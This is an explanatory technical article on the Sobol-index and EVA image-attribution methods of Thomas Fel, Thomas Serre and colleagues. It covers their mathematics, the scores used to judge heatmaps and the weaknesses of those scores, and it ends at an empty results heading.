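# Sobol indices and EVA: two image-attribution methods from Thomas Fel and Thomas Serre

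## What a heatmap explanation is and how it is scored

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as dog, cow and goldfish. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which compute their scores through millions of small arithmetic steps, and nobody can tell from those steps why a particular picture was classified as "cow". The most common way to try to explain such a result is an attribution method, a procedure that scores each part of an input for its importance to the model's output. For pictures, researchers usually show these scores as a heatmap over the image, with the hottest colours on the pixels that mattered most.

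Thomas Fel, Thomas Serre and their co-authors developed two such methods, Sobol and EVA. Serre is a professor at Brown University and at ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse. He supervised Fel's doctoral thesis in Toulouse, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024). Their co-authors include researchers at Airbus, the French railway company SNCF and the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space.

Fel and colleagues published a critique of attribution between their two methods. In November 2021, *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène et al., 2021) introduced the Sobol method, which measures a region's importance by its share of the variance in the model's output. In December, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel et al., 2021) reported an experiment with 1,150 people on whether heatmaps help anyone understand a model. The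 benefit varied widely from task to task. In February 2022, *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe et al., 2022) introduced EVA, which derives importance from proved limits on the model's output.

### One picture and two kinds of access

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows how a heatmap can help explain a classifier's mistake. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, reported a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of several sheep. The heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and only the white animals counted towards "sheep". The three researchers suspect that the training data held few black sheep, which a developer could check and fix. The heatmap marks only a location in the image. People looked at that location and inferred that the colour of the wool was probably the cause.

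Attribution methods differ in how much access to the model they need. A black-box method uses only the model's outputs. It changes the picture, runs the model again and compares the scores, so it works on a model that a company rents through a web service and cannot open. A white-box method uses the model's weights, its activations (the values inside the network while it processes a picture) or its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as some value changes). This access usually makes it much faster. The computation a black-box method needs depends on the number of forward passes, or runs of the model on one input.

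### The older methods and their faults

Occlusion is the simplest black-box method. It covers one patch of the picture at a time with a baseline value, often grey or black, and records how far the class score falls. The importance of patch *i* is *f*(*x*), the score for the whole picture, minus the score with patch *i* covered.

RISE, the black-box method of Petsiuk and colleagues, covers many parts of the picture at once. Each mask starts as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell has an even chance of staying visible. RISE then stretches the grid to the size of the picture, with soft edges. A pixel's importance is the average class score over the masks that leave it visible.

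The other methods that matter for later comparisons are white-box:

- Saliency takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, that is, how strongly the score reacts to a tiny change in that pixel. It is fast, but it covers only the immediate neighbourhood of the picture, and the maps tend to be noisy.
- SmoothGrad reduces the noise by adding random disturbances to many copies of the picture and averaging their gradients.
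- Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline image, usually black, to the real one. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its real value and its baseline value.
- Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, whose layers hold stacks of coarse maps of where certain patterns occur. It weights each map in the last such layer by its average gradient, adds the maps up, drops negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the picture.

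Fel and his co-authors set out to correct three faults in this family. The most obvious is in Occlusion, which tests regions one at a time and so misses interactions between them. Suppose a classifier recognises a face by its eyes, and either eye is enough. Covering one eye barely lowers the score, because the other is still visible. Occlusion would therefore mark both eyes as unimportant, although covering them together would make the prediction fail.

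RISE covers several regions at once, so its averages reflect interactions between them, but it needs many forward passes. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per picture for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and they call the method computationally heavy. In the Sobol paper, Fel and colleagues measured about 13 seconds per heatmap for RISE on ResNet50, compared with 0.015 seconds for Grad-CAM.

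The remaining problem is that no sample covers every perturbation, however many passes are run. (A perturbation is any controlled change to the input, such as greying out a region or shifting pixel values within a set limit.) In the EVA paper, Fel and colleagues illustrate this with LIME, a black-box method that cuts the picture into segments, switches random groups of them off and fits a simple linear model with one weight per segment. With 64 segments, each either on or off, there are 2<sup>64</sup> combinations, more than 10<sup>19</sup>. A few thousand samples cover a tiny fraction of these, and if segments can also fade to intermediate shades, the number of combinations is infinite. The Sobol method addresses the interactions and the amount of computation but still relies on sampling, which EVA tries to avoid.

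### How researchers score a heatmap

Researchers have no correct heatmap to compare with, so they use substitutes. One of these, the Pointing Game, uses boxes that people have drawn around each object. A method scores a hit if the hottest pixel in its heatmap for "dog" falls inside the dog's box. A higher hit rate is better, but it should be compared with a simple baseline. In the Sobol paper's comparison, always picking the centre of the picture scores a hit 69.6% of the time on the Pascal VOC photographs and 27.8% on the harder MS COCO set.

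The Pointing Game is flawed because it rewards a heatmap for agreeing with people. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars by the road beneath them. A heatmap that correctly marked the road would lose the point. Fel also recounts an experiment in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced a network's weights with random numbers. Some attribution methods still produced coherent, plausible maps. A sensible-looking heatmap is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. The remaining scores are meant to measure faithfulness without human annotation.

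Deletion sets image regions to a baseline value one after another, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important, and tracks the class score. If the heatmap is right, the score should drop quickly. The metric is the area under the class-score curve, so lower is better.

Suppose a picture has four equal regions (the dog's head, its body, grass and sky), and the model gives "dog" a score of 0.90. Heatmap A ranks the regions in the order listed, and heatmap B ranks them in reverse.

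| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" score, heatmap A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "Dog" score, heatmap B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Each step removes a quarter of the picture, so the area is 0.25 times the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring scores. For heatmap A that is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.275 + 0.125 + 0.075), or about 0.28. For heatmap B it is 0.25 × (0.89 + 0.84 + 0.70 + 0.325), or about 0.69, so heatmap A is better because its area is smaller.

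Insertion instead starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds regions back, hottest first. A good heatmap makes the score rise early, so a higher Insertion score is better. With the same baseline, inserting regions in one order produces the same pictures as deleting them in the reverse order. In the example, heatmap A's Insertion score therefore equals heatmap B's Deletion score, 0.69.

μFidelity also uses the sizes of the importance scores, where Deletion and Insertion use only their order. It comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. One picks a random set of regions, often 20% of the total, sets them to the baseline value and notes how far the class score falls. After many such draws, μFidelity is the correlation between those falls and the summed importance of the regions removed. Higher is better, and 1 is perfect.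 A high value is no compliment to the classifier. When Fel damaged networks by adding noise to their weights or training them on wrong labels, the μFidelity of the heatmaps hardly moved, which is reasonable for a score that only asks whether the map fits the model, good or bad.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) introduced Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*. It measures the smallest change to the hottest regions alone that flips the model's decision, without removing anything. If those regions matter, a small change should be enough. Hsieh and colleagues repeat the measurement for growing numbers of regions and take the area under the curve, so lower is better. This is a somewhat different idea of importance, because an empty patch in a picture of a handwritten "2" can count as important if a stroke there would turn the digit into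 a "0" or an "8".

### Where the scores mislead

Deletion, Insertion and μFidelity all depend on the baseline value. If the baseline is grey, "removing" a region that is already grey changes nothing, so the region looks unimportant whatever its role in the decision. Hsieh and colleagues point out that a black baseline favours bright pixels, so explanations tuned to such a score often leave out dark objects, such as a dark-coloured dog. Some attribution methods have the same bias. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a value of zero, because it multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Colin and colleagues note that removal-based scores favour methods that use the same baseline internally.

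Any way of removing part of an image can itself affect the classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that pasting an oval piece of an image onto a plain canvas may lead the classifier to predict a balloon. Blurring creates fewer sharp edges, but a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore used constant values for Deletion and a blurred canvas for Insertion. The Sobol paper uses grey for both, and the EVA paper draws random values. Deletion scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same method.

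Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, observe that Deletion favours sharp maps and Insertion favours spread-out ones, which they think explains why RISE does so well on Insertion. They prefer Deletion, as does the Sobol paper, because the early steps count most, and those steps use images close to the original in Deletion but close to a blank one in Insertion. This is a fair reason, but the choice also favours the papers' own methods, which beat RISE on Deletion, while RISE is strong on Insertion.

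Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> avoids the baseline problem but has its own bias. Finding the smallest change that flips a decision is intractable for modern networks, so researchers estimate it with an adversarial attack, which searches for small changes that flip the decision. The attack can miss a smaller change that exists. The score also favors methods that build their heatmaps with the same attack. Fel and colleagues make this criticism in the EVA paper about Greedy-AS, which Hsieh and colleagues designed for their own score.

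Other scores have the same problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three established criteria, two of them closely related to Deletion and Insertion, and proves that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The paper attributes this to the word "faithful", which leaves open what an explanation claims about the model and which changes to the input should test that claim. The choice of score therefore partly determines which explanation ranks highest.

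## The Sobol method: importance as a share of variance

Like RISE, the Sobol method repeatedly hides many parts of a picture at once and records the class score each time. RISE averages those scores, whereas the Sobol method measures how much they vary and divides the variance among the regions of the picture. The idea comes from sensitivity analysis, which physicists and economists use to find the inputs that matter most in a complicated model. The mathematician Ilya Sobol published his indices in 1993, and Fel and colleagues adapted them to image classifiers.

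### From masks to a heatmap

The method divides the picture into an 11 by 11 grid of *d* = 121 regions. Each region *i* gets an independent random number *M*<sub>i</sub>, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the region stays visible. A pixel with value *x* becomes *M*<sub>i</sub>*x* + (1 − *M*<sub>i</sub>)*μ*, where *μ* is the baseline value, so the region is unchanged when *M*<sub>i</sub> is 1, replaced by the baseline when it is 0, and partly faded in between. Fel and colleagues chose a continuous range because it let them explore the model's response more finely than switching regions on and off. Blurring each region by a varying amount would also work.

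The model then scores every masked picture. The class score, *f*, changes from mask to mask, and the method divides up its variance, Var(*f*). A theorem that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948 splits *f* uniquely into a constant, one term for each region, one for each pair of regions, one for each triple and so on, 2<sup>*d*</sup> terms in all. When the masks are independent, these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to Var(*f*). Dividing each variance by Var(*f*) gives the Sobol indices, which sum to 1.

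Nobody could compute 2<sup>121</sup> indices, but two summaries per region are within reach. The first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance due to one region acting alone:

*S*<sub>i</sub> = Var(E[*f* | *M*<sub>i</sub>]) / Var(*f*)

To obtain it, one fixes the visibility of region *i*, averages the score over all masks for the other regions, and sees how far that average moves as *M*<sub>i</sub> changes. The total Sobol index adds the region's share in every interaction:

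*S*<sub>Ti</sub> = E[Var(*f* | all masks except *M*<sub>i</sub>)] / Var(*f*)

To compute the total index of region *i*, one fixes every other region, measures the variance that region *i* still causes, and averages this over the settings of the others. The total index is never smaller than the first-order index, and the difference between them is the region's contribution through interactions with other regions. In one of the paper's pictures, the ear tips of a lynx matter only if an eye is also visible, so they stand out on the map of total indices. The regions' total indices can sum to more than 1, because an interaction between two regions counts towards both.

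Computing these averages directly would take far too many forward passes. Fel and colleagues therefore use an estimator that Michiel Jansen published in 1999. It needs two independent sets of *N* masks, A and B. For each region *i* it also needs a set C<sup>(i)</sup>, which copies A except that the values for region *i* come from B. Mask number *j* in A and its counterpart in C<sup>(i)</sup> then differ in region *i* only. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance, which gives the estimate of the total index:

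*Ŝ*<sub>Ti</sub> = (1/2*N*) Σ<sub>j</sub> (*f*(A<sub>j</sub>) − *f*(C<sub>j</sub><sup>(i)</sup>))² / *V̂*

*V̂* is the variance of the scores for A. The first-order index uses B in place of A, since B and C<sup>(i)</sup> have region *i* in common and nothing else:

*Ŝ*<sub>i</sub> = 1 − (1/2*N*) Σ<sub>j</sub> (*f*(B<sub>j</sub>) − *f*(C<sub>j</sub><sup>(i)</sup>))² / *V̂*

The model has to score A, B and one set C<sup>(i)</sup> for each region, which comes to *N*(*d* + 2) forward passes. With *N* = 32 and *d* = 121 that is 32 × 123 = 3,936, about half of the 8,000 that RISE uses. (The heatmap shows only total indices, and their formula does not use the scores for B, so 3,904 would do.)

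Each region's importance is thus estimated from only 32 squared differences, so Fel and colleagues use quasi-Monte Carlo sampling to choose the masks. The masks come from a fixed sequence of points that covers the range of possible masks more evenly than random draws would, so the averages usually settle with fewer masks. Finally, they smoothly enlarge the grid of 121 indices to the size of the picture.

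### Either eye, or both

The earlier classifier that recognises a face by either eye shows what the indices capture and what they lose. Let its score be *f* = *M*<sub>1</sub> + *M*<sub>2</sub> − *M*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub>, where *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the masks for the two eyes. The score is 1 if either eye is fully visible and 0 if both are hidden, so Occlusion gives both eyes an importance of zero.

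For the Sobol indices, rewrite the score in Hoeffding's form:

*f* = 3/4 + ½(*M*<sub>1</sub> − ½) + ½(*M*<sub>2</sub> − ½) − (*M*<sub>1</sub> − ½)(*M*<sub>2</sub> − ½)

A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. Each eye's own term therefore has a variance of 1/4 × 1/12, or 3/144, and the interaction has 1/12 × 1/12, or 1/144. The total variance is 7/144. Each eye gets a first-order index of 3/7 and, with the interaction added, a total index of 4/7, so both eyes now correctly count as important.

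Now suppose that the classifier needs both eyes, so that *f* = *M*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub>. In Hoeffding's form, the constant becomes 1/4, the last term gets a plus sign, and the other terms stay the same. Neither change affects the variances, so every index is the same as before, and the Sobol map cannot show whether the classifier needs both eyes or only one. Occlusion distinguishes the two cases, although it gets one of them badly wrong.

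| Score for each eye | Either eye is enough | Both eyes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| First-order Sobol index | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| Total Sobol index | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| Signed Sobol | 0 | 4/7 |

A share of variance is never negative, so a region that counts against the class looks the same as one that counts for it. Fel and colleagues added the signed variant in the last row to tell them apart. It multiplies the total index by the sign of the Occlusion effect, which is +1 if hiding the region lowers the score and −1 if hiding it raises the score. When either eye is enough, hiding just one has no effect, so the sign is zero and both eyes disappear from the map. A real network will rarely give an exact zero, but when two regions can substitute for each other, a tiny difference in the score may decide an important region's sign.

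### The tests of 2021

According to the Sobol paper's abstract, the method is more accurate than the leading white-box methods and much faster than other black-box methods. The claim about speed held. On ResNet50, a Sobol map took 6.4 seconds, about half as long as a RISE map but still hundreds of times as long as a Grad-CAM map.

In the Pointing Game, total Sobol indices beat RISE on both networks and both sets of photographs, for instance by 89.6% to 86.4% for ResNet50 on Pascal VOC. For VGG16, the signed variant beat all other methods, white-box ones included, on both sets, with 89.8% on Pascal VOC and 55.2% on MS COCO. For ResNet50, the white-box method cMWP came first on both, with 90.7% and 58.5%. Fel and colleagues think the sign often helps because these photographs tend to show several kinds of object. If a picture shows a dog and a cat, hiding the cat may change the "dog" score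 more than hiding the dog does, in which case an unsigned map would point to the cat.

Deletion is a more direct test of faithfulness. Fel and colleagues ran it on four networks, using 2,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Lower scores are better, and the last row shows the scores for removing pixels in random order.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
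|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (white-box) | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| SmoothGrad (white-box) | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Grad-CAM (white-box) | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.122 |
| Sobol, total | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Sobol, signed | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
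| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

Total Sobol indices were the best black-box method on all four networks, but they did not surpass the white-box methods. Sobol beat Integrated Gradients by 0.002 on ResNet50V2 and lost to it by 0.013 or 0.014 on the other three networks. The win means little, because a later test on 1,000 pictures in *Making Sense of Dependence* had error margins of 0.003 for Sobol and 0.005 for Integrated Gradients. Fel and colleagues are more careful in the Sobol paper's conclusion than in its abstract, and call the results comparable to those of the best white-box methods. On Insertion, which they left to the appendix, Sobol was well behind RISE and Grad-CAM on every network (0.370 against 0.546 and 0.524 on ResNet50V2).

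Fel and colleagues take the gap between total and first-order indices (0.121 against 0.170 on ResNet50V2) as evidence that interactions matter. They are probably right, but sampling error may account for part of the gap. The first-order formula subtracts a number close to 1 from 1, and with only 32 samples the error can easily exceed the small index that remains. On EfficientNet and MobileNetV2, the first-order maps did slightly worse than a random order, which looks more like noise than an accurate map of what each region does alone.

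On ResNet50V2, the Deletion score improved from 0.151 with 492 passes to 0.123 with 1,968 and then barely changed, so about half of the 3,936 passes would have been enough. Fel and colleagues also compared Sobol maps with RISE maps on 500 pictures, using EfficientNet and a 7 by 7 grid for both. For each method, they made a reference map with 10,000 passes and compared its ranking of the regions with the rankings from maps made with fewer passes. The rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE after 1,000 passes, and 0.97 and 0.73 after 7,000.

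This test measures stability. Each method's maps were compared only with that method's own reference, so a method that returned the same wrong map every time would have scored a perfect 1. The test does show that running Sobol twice will give much the same map. It also casts some doubt on the RISE reference, because RISE still correlated with it at only 0.73 after 7,000 passes and had probably not settled by 10,000.

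Fel and colleagues also repeated Adebayo's check on another network, Inception V3. The Sobol maps changed as the team reset the network's layers one after another, so the method passed, though this check is only a minimal requirement.

The paper's other experiment was on text, where Sobol did worse than Occlusion, the simplest method. Fel and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from film reviews and two models that classify reviews as positive or negative, one of them the language model BERT. A word cannot be half visible, so they kept it if its mask value was above 0.5 and removed it otherwise. They then deleted up to 20 words from each sentence in order of importance and tracked the model's score, as in Deletion, where lower is better. On BERT, Occlusion, which removes one word at a time, scored 0.531, the signed Sobol variant 0.598 and the plain total index 0.662. The gradient-based methods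 scored 0.682 or more.

### What the indices depend on

Fel and colleagues blame this weaker result on their masks, which removed half of the words on average and so often removed the few that determined the model's prediction. When they used the same model and sentences but removed only about 5% of the words, the signed variant improved from 0.598 to 0.527, just ahead of Occlusion. This change also made the method more like Occlusion, since a mask that removes so few words often tests one word alone.

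The shares depend on the distribution of masks and the baseline value, both of which the user picks. Hoeffding's theorem guarantees that the shares add up for any such choice, but it doesn't determine which masks to use. In the example with the eyes, suppose instead that each eye is either fully visible or fully hidden, with equal probability. For the same classifier, the first-order indices fall from 3/7 to 1/3, the total indices rise from 4/7 to 2/3, and the interaction's share of the variance rises from 1/7 to 1/3.

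The variance is measured over many altered copies of the picture, in which each region is faded to grey by a random amount, half on average. Few of these copies look like anything in the classifier's training data. A Sobol map therefore shows which regions drive the score when all regions fade at random. Concluding that the same regions explain the model's answer for the intact picture requires a further assumption, which the theory does not justify.

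Recent work on language models shows how much the choice of perturbation can matter. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) applied Jansen's formula to the internal components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, while it completed factual sentences. They either set each component's output to zero or replaced it with the output for a different sentence. For a block in the first layer, replacement gave an index 2.3 times as large as zeroing did. For similar blocks in late layers, the two indices were about equal or zeroing gave the larger one. When replacement does more harm than zeroing, they conclude that the component carries information the task needs. For images, this suggests that a region's measured importance depends on what replaces it.

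### HSIC and later tests

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux went after the number of passes in *Making Sense of Dependence*. The factor *d* + 2 in the Sobol method comes from the separate set of masks for each region. Their method needs only one set of *p* masks for all regions. It relies on the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of how far two quantities are from being statistically independent. Each region of a 7 by 7 grid is switched on or off at random, and the method then looks at pairs of masked pictures. If pairs that agree on region *i* also tend to have similar scores, the score depends on region *i*, and the region counts as important. The estimate is

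HSIC<sub>i</sub> = tr(*KHLH*) / (*p* − 1)²

where the table *K* records how far each pair of masks agrees on the region, *L* records how similar their scores are, *H* subtracts the averages, and tr is the sum along the diagonal. For the same order of error, this takes *p* passes where the Sobol method takes *p*(*d* + 2).

With 1,536 passes, HSIC scored 0.105 on Deletion for ResNet50, against 0.121 for Sobol, and took 1.7 seconds against 5.3. With 764 passes it scored 0.106 and took under a second. HSIC also beat Sobol on the other three networks. On μFidelity the two methods were within each other's error margins. The table also weakens a claim of the 2021 paper, because RISE now beat Sobol on Deletion for ResNet50 (0.114) and VGG16 (0.106). Small differences in the table deserve caution, because all eight Sobol scores for Deletion and Insertion match those of 2021 to the third decimal, although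 the new test used half as many pictures. The three researchers probably copied these scores from the earlier paper, in which case the methods were not tested on exactly the same pictures.

HSIC can also identify which regions interact, whereas a total Sobol index reveals only that a region interacts with something. The interaction between two regions is their joint HSIC minus the HSIC of each alone. In a picture of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers was 9.2, higher than the 8.2 for the most important single region, around the eye and forehead. But an ordinary HSIC map scores regions one at a time and can miss those that matter only in combination. The paper's appendix gives an example in which the output depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is high. HSIC is zero for each input alone, while their total Sobol indices would be well above zero. HSIC takes less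 computation, but it captures such interactions only if it is also computed for pairs of regions.

*Less is More* (2025) describes a black-box method that searches for a small set of regions sufficient for the prediction, and reports scores 34.5% better than HSIC's on Deletion and 47.0% better on Insertion.

Other researchers have applied the Sobol method in new areas. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) computes the indices on wavelet coefficients, which separate a picture into coarse shapes and fine detail, so the map shows both the scale and the location of what mattered. In *Interpreto* (2025), Poché, Mullor and colleagues present a software library for explaining language models, with Sobol as one of its four perturbation-based methods.

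In *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025) tested Sobol on a network that detects manipulated faces. They scored each map by how far small changes to its top regions could mislead the detector. Sobol did better than RISE on all four kinds of manipulation with about half the passes, but LIME did better than Sobol. The test may favour LIME, since it segments pictures with the same algorithm that LIME used. When the researchers replaced hidden regions with pieces of a subtly altered copy of the picture instead of a blur, Sobol's scores improved for three kinds of manipulation and got worse for the fourth.

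All four networks in the 2021 Deletion test were convolutional, but many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and relate every patch to the others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks of both kinds and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. The benchmark includes RISE, LIME and Occlusion but neither Sobol nor HSIC, so it does not show whether Sobol would still outperform RISE on transformers.

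## EVA: importance from verified bounds

The Sobol method estimates importance from a sample of masked images, and the estimate depends on what replaces the hidden regions. EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis) is meant to avoid both problems. It lets every pixel value change by at most a fixed amount ε and calculates bounds on the class scores that hold for every combination of changes. Proving these bounds requires the network's weights.

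### Sending intervals through a network

A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up and replaces a negative result with zero. If each input is known only to lie in some interval, the lowest possible sum uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. The highest possible sum uses the opposite ends. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest kind of verified perturbation analysis, repeats this calculation layer by layer to get an interval for each class score.

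Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) work through a toy network in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. It has two classes and three inputs, set to 0, 1 and 1. If the first input varies between 0 and 1 while the others stay fixed, a neuron with weights 2, 2 and 1 receives at least 0 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 and at most 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. At the last layer, the predicted class scores between 46 and 55, and the other class between 15 and 22. These intervals do not overlap, so no value of the first input in that range can change the decision.

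These limits are verified bounds, which hold for every perturbation in the set. EVA computes them without sampling, using every weight in the network, so it is a white-box method. Sampled outputs alone could not guarantee these bounds, because the score might jump between two tested images.

IBP's intervals are always valid but often far too wide, because the method ignores that neurons depend on the same pixels. If two neurons both have the value *x*, with *x* between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but IBP bounds it between −1 and 1. Such errors grow with depth. Tighter methods describe each neuron's limits as linear functions of earlier values, which lets some shared terms cancel. Fel and colleagues use two such methods. Forward works from the input to the output, and Backward, also known as CROWN, works back from the output. Both need more computation than IBP, so the size of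 the network limits which method can be used.

### Adversarial overlap

For a picture *x*, a predicted class *c* and a set *B* of permitted perturbations, the adversarial overlap is the largest margin by which a rival class can beat the predicted one:

AO(*B*) = max [*f*<sub>c′</sub>(*x* + δ) − *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x* + δ)], over all δ in *B* and all rivals *c*′

The exact maximum is out of reach for most networks, so Fel and colleagues replace it with a verified upper bound. They take the highest upper limit among the rivals and subtract the lower limit of the predicted class:

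*U*(*B*) = max<sub>c′</sub> upper(*f*<sub>c′</sub>) − lower(*f*<sub>c</sub>)

If *U*(*B*) is zero or less, no perturbation in *B* can make another class score higher than the predicted class, though at exactly zero a tie is possible. In the toy network, *U* is 22 − 46 = −24. A positive value is inconclusive, because either the decision is fragile or the bound is loose.

To score a region *u*, one repeats the calculation with a smaller set *B*<sub>u</sub>, in which region *u* keeps its original pixels and everything else may still shift. The score is the drop in the bound:

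EVA(*u*) = *U*(*B*) − *U*(*B*<sub>u</sub>)

A region scores high if holding it fixed greatly lowers the verified bound on how far another class can outscore the predicted one. All the other regions can still vary, so the score reflects interactions with them. The paper's experiments use a 12 by 12 grid, which requires one bound for the whole image and one for each of the 144 cells.

The experiments make little use of the certificate. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, *U* averaged 1.55 even with the tightest bounds, so for a typical picture EVA compared two bounds without proving the decision safe. The permitted shifts were also large, up to 0.5 for each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifts of that size can turn any picture a uniform grey, and few decisions could stay the same under such a change.

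EVA can also explain why the model did not choose another class. To do this, it restricts the overlap to that class and calculates separate maps for brightening and darkening the pixels. For a picture of a 4 and the target class 9, the combined map marks where adding or removing a stroke would bring the digit closer to a 9. Fel and colleagues show such maps only for MNIST.

### A valid bound can give a wrong ranking

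An EVA score is the difference between two upper bounds, so it can be larger or smaller than the true drop in overlap. For example, a picture might have three variables, each of which can change by an amount δ<sub>i</sub> of up to 0.5 in either direction. The predicted class scores 1 + δ<sub>3</sub> and its rival scores 3δ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub> + δ<sub>3</sub>. The third variable changes both scores equally, so it has no effect on the decision.

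The rival's margin is 3δ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub> − 1, which is at most 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1. Bounding each class separately, as in the formula for *U*, gives at most 2.5 for the rival and at least 0.5 for the predicted class, so the bound on the margin is 2. No single perturbation produces both values, because the rival reaches 2.5 only when δ<sub>3</sub> = 0.5 and the predicted class reaches 0.5 only when δ<sub>3</sub> = −0.5.

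| Variable held fixed | True overlap | True drop | Separate bounds | EVA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | | 2.0 | |
| δ<sub>1</sub> | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| δ<sub>2</sub> | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| δ<sub>3</sub> | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Every bound in the table is valid, but the irrelevant third variable still ranks above the relevant second one, so covering every perturbation does not guarantee a correct ranking. The separate bounds also fail to certify that the decision is safe when δ<sub>1</sub> is fixed, because the bound for that case is still positive.

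Bounding the difference between the two classes directly would avoid this case, because δ<sub>3</sub> cancels before the maximum is taken. The later paper *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) does this by enclosing each difference in a single linear function, and the verifiers described in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) also bound the worst-case difference. The EVA paper's formula does not bound the difference directly, so anyone using its released code should check which of the two quantities the code calculates. In a deep network, even a direct bound can be looser for some regions than for others, which can distort the ranking.

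### What the theorems cover

Fel and colleagues prove that EVA is optimal in a limited sense for Robustness-S<sub>r</sub>, a score based on the smallest change to the highest-scoring regions that flips the decision. They assume that the smallest perturbation that changes the decision is unique, and they set the radius ε to its size. They call a variable essential if this perturbation changes it. Under these assumptions, every essential variable gets a positive EVA score and every other variable gets zero. If there are *k* essential variables, they fill the top *k* places, and from step *k* onwards no other ranking allows a smaller change to flip the decision. The theorem doesn't cover the steps before *k* or the order of the essential variables.

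If the nearest perturbation changes every pixel, *k* is the total number of pixels. The theorem then covers only the last step, where every ranking includes the whole picture, so it doesn't distinguish one ranking from another. This usually happens when the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in the experiments. Changing a pixel that affects the margin can then help flip the decision without making the perturbation larger, so the nearest perturbation will almost always change it. A pixel with no effect could take any permitted value, in which case the nearest perturbation is not unique.

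The proof also uses the exact overlap, whereas EVA uses the bound, and the theorem fails for the quantity EVA calculates. In the three-variable example, suppose the limit applies to the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation. The smallest perturbation that brings the rival level is then (0.3, 0.1, 0), so the third variable is inessential and should score zero. With separate bounds, the scores are about 0.60, 0.05 and 0.37, which puts the third variable above the second, even though the second is essential.

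The scores also depend on the assumption about the radius. Suppose the earlier classifier that needs both eyes has the score *M*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub>, and the rival class has a constant score of 0.5. If the radius lets both eyes fade just enough to flip the decision, to a visibility of about 0.71 each, fixing either eye prevents the flip, and both get a positive score. If the radius is large enough to hide an eye completely, fixing one eye doesn't prevent the flip, because hiding the other is enough to cause it. Both eyes then score zero, even with the exact overlap. Fel and colleagues used one radius for a whole set of pictures instead of fitting it to each picture, so their experiments do not meet this assumption either.

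A second theorem concerns the stability of the explanation when the picture changes slightly. If the network's output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its input, then changing the picture by at most *r* changes an EVA score by at most 4*L*(ε + *r*). This guarantee is weak, because it allows a change of up to 4*L*ε even when the picture barely changes. For the exact overlap, a simpler argument gives a bound of 4*L**r*. Under the same perturbation, the margins of the two pictures differ by at most 2*L**r*, so their maximum margins also differ by at most 2*L**r*, and the score contains two such maxima. Both bounds grow with *L*, which can be very large for a deep network.

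### Results on two small networks and a large one

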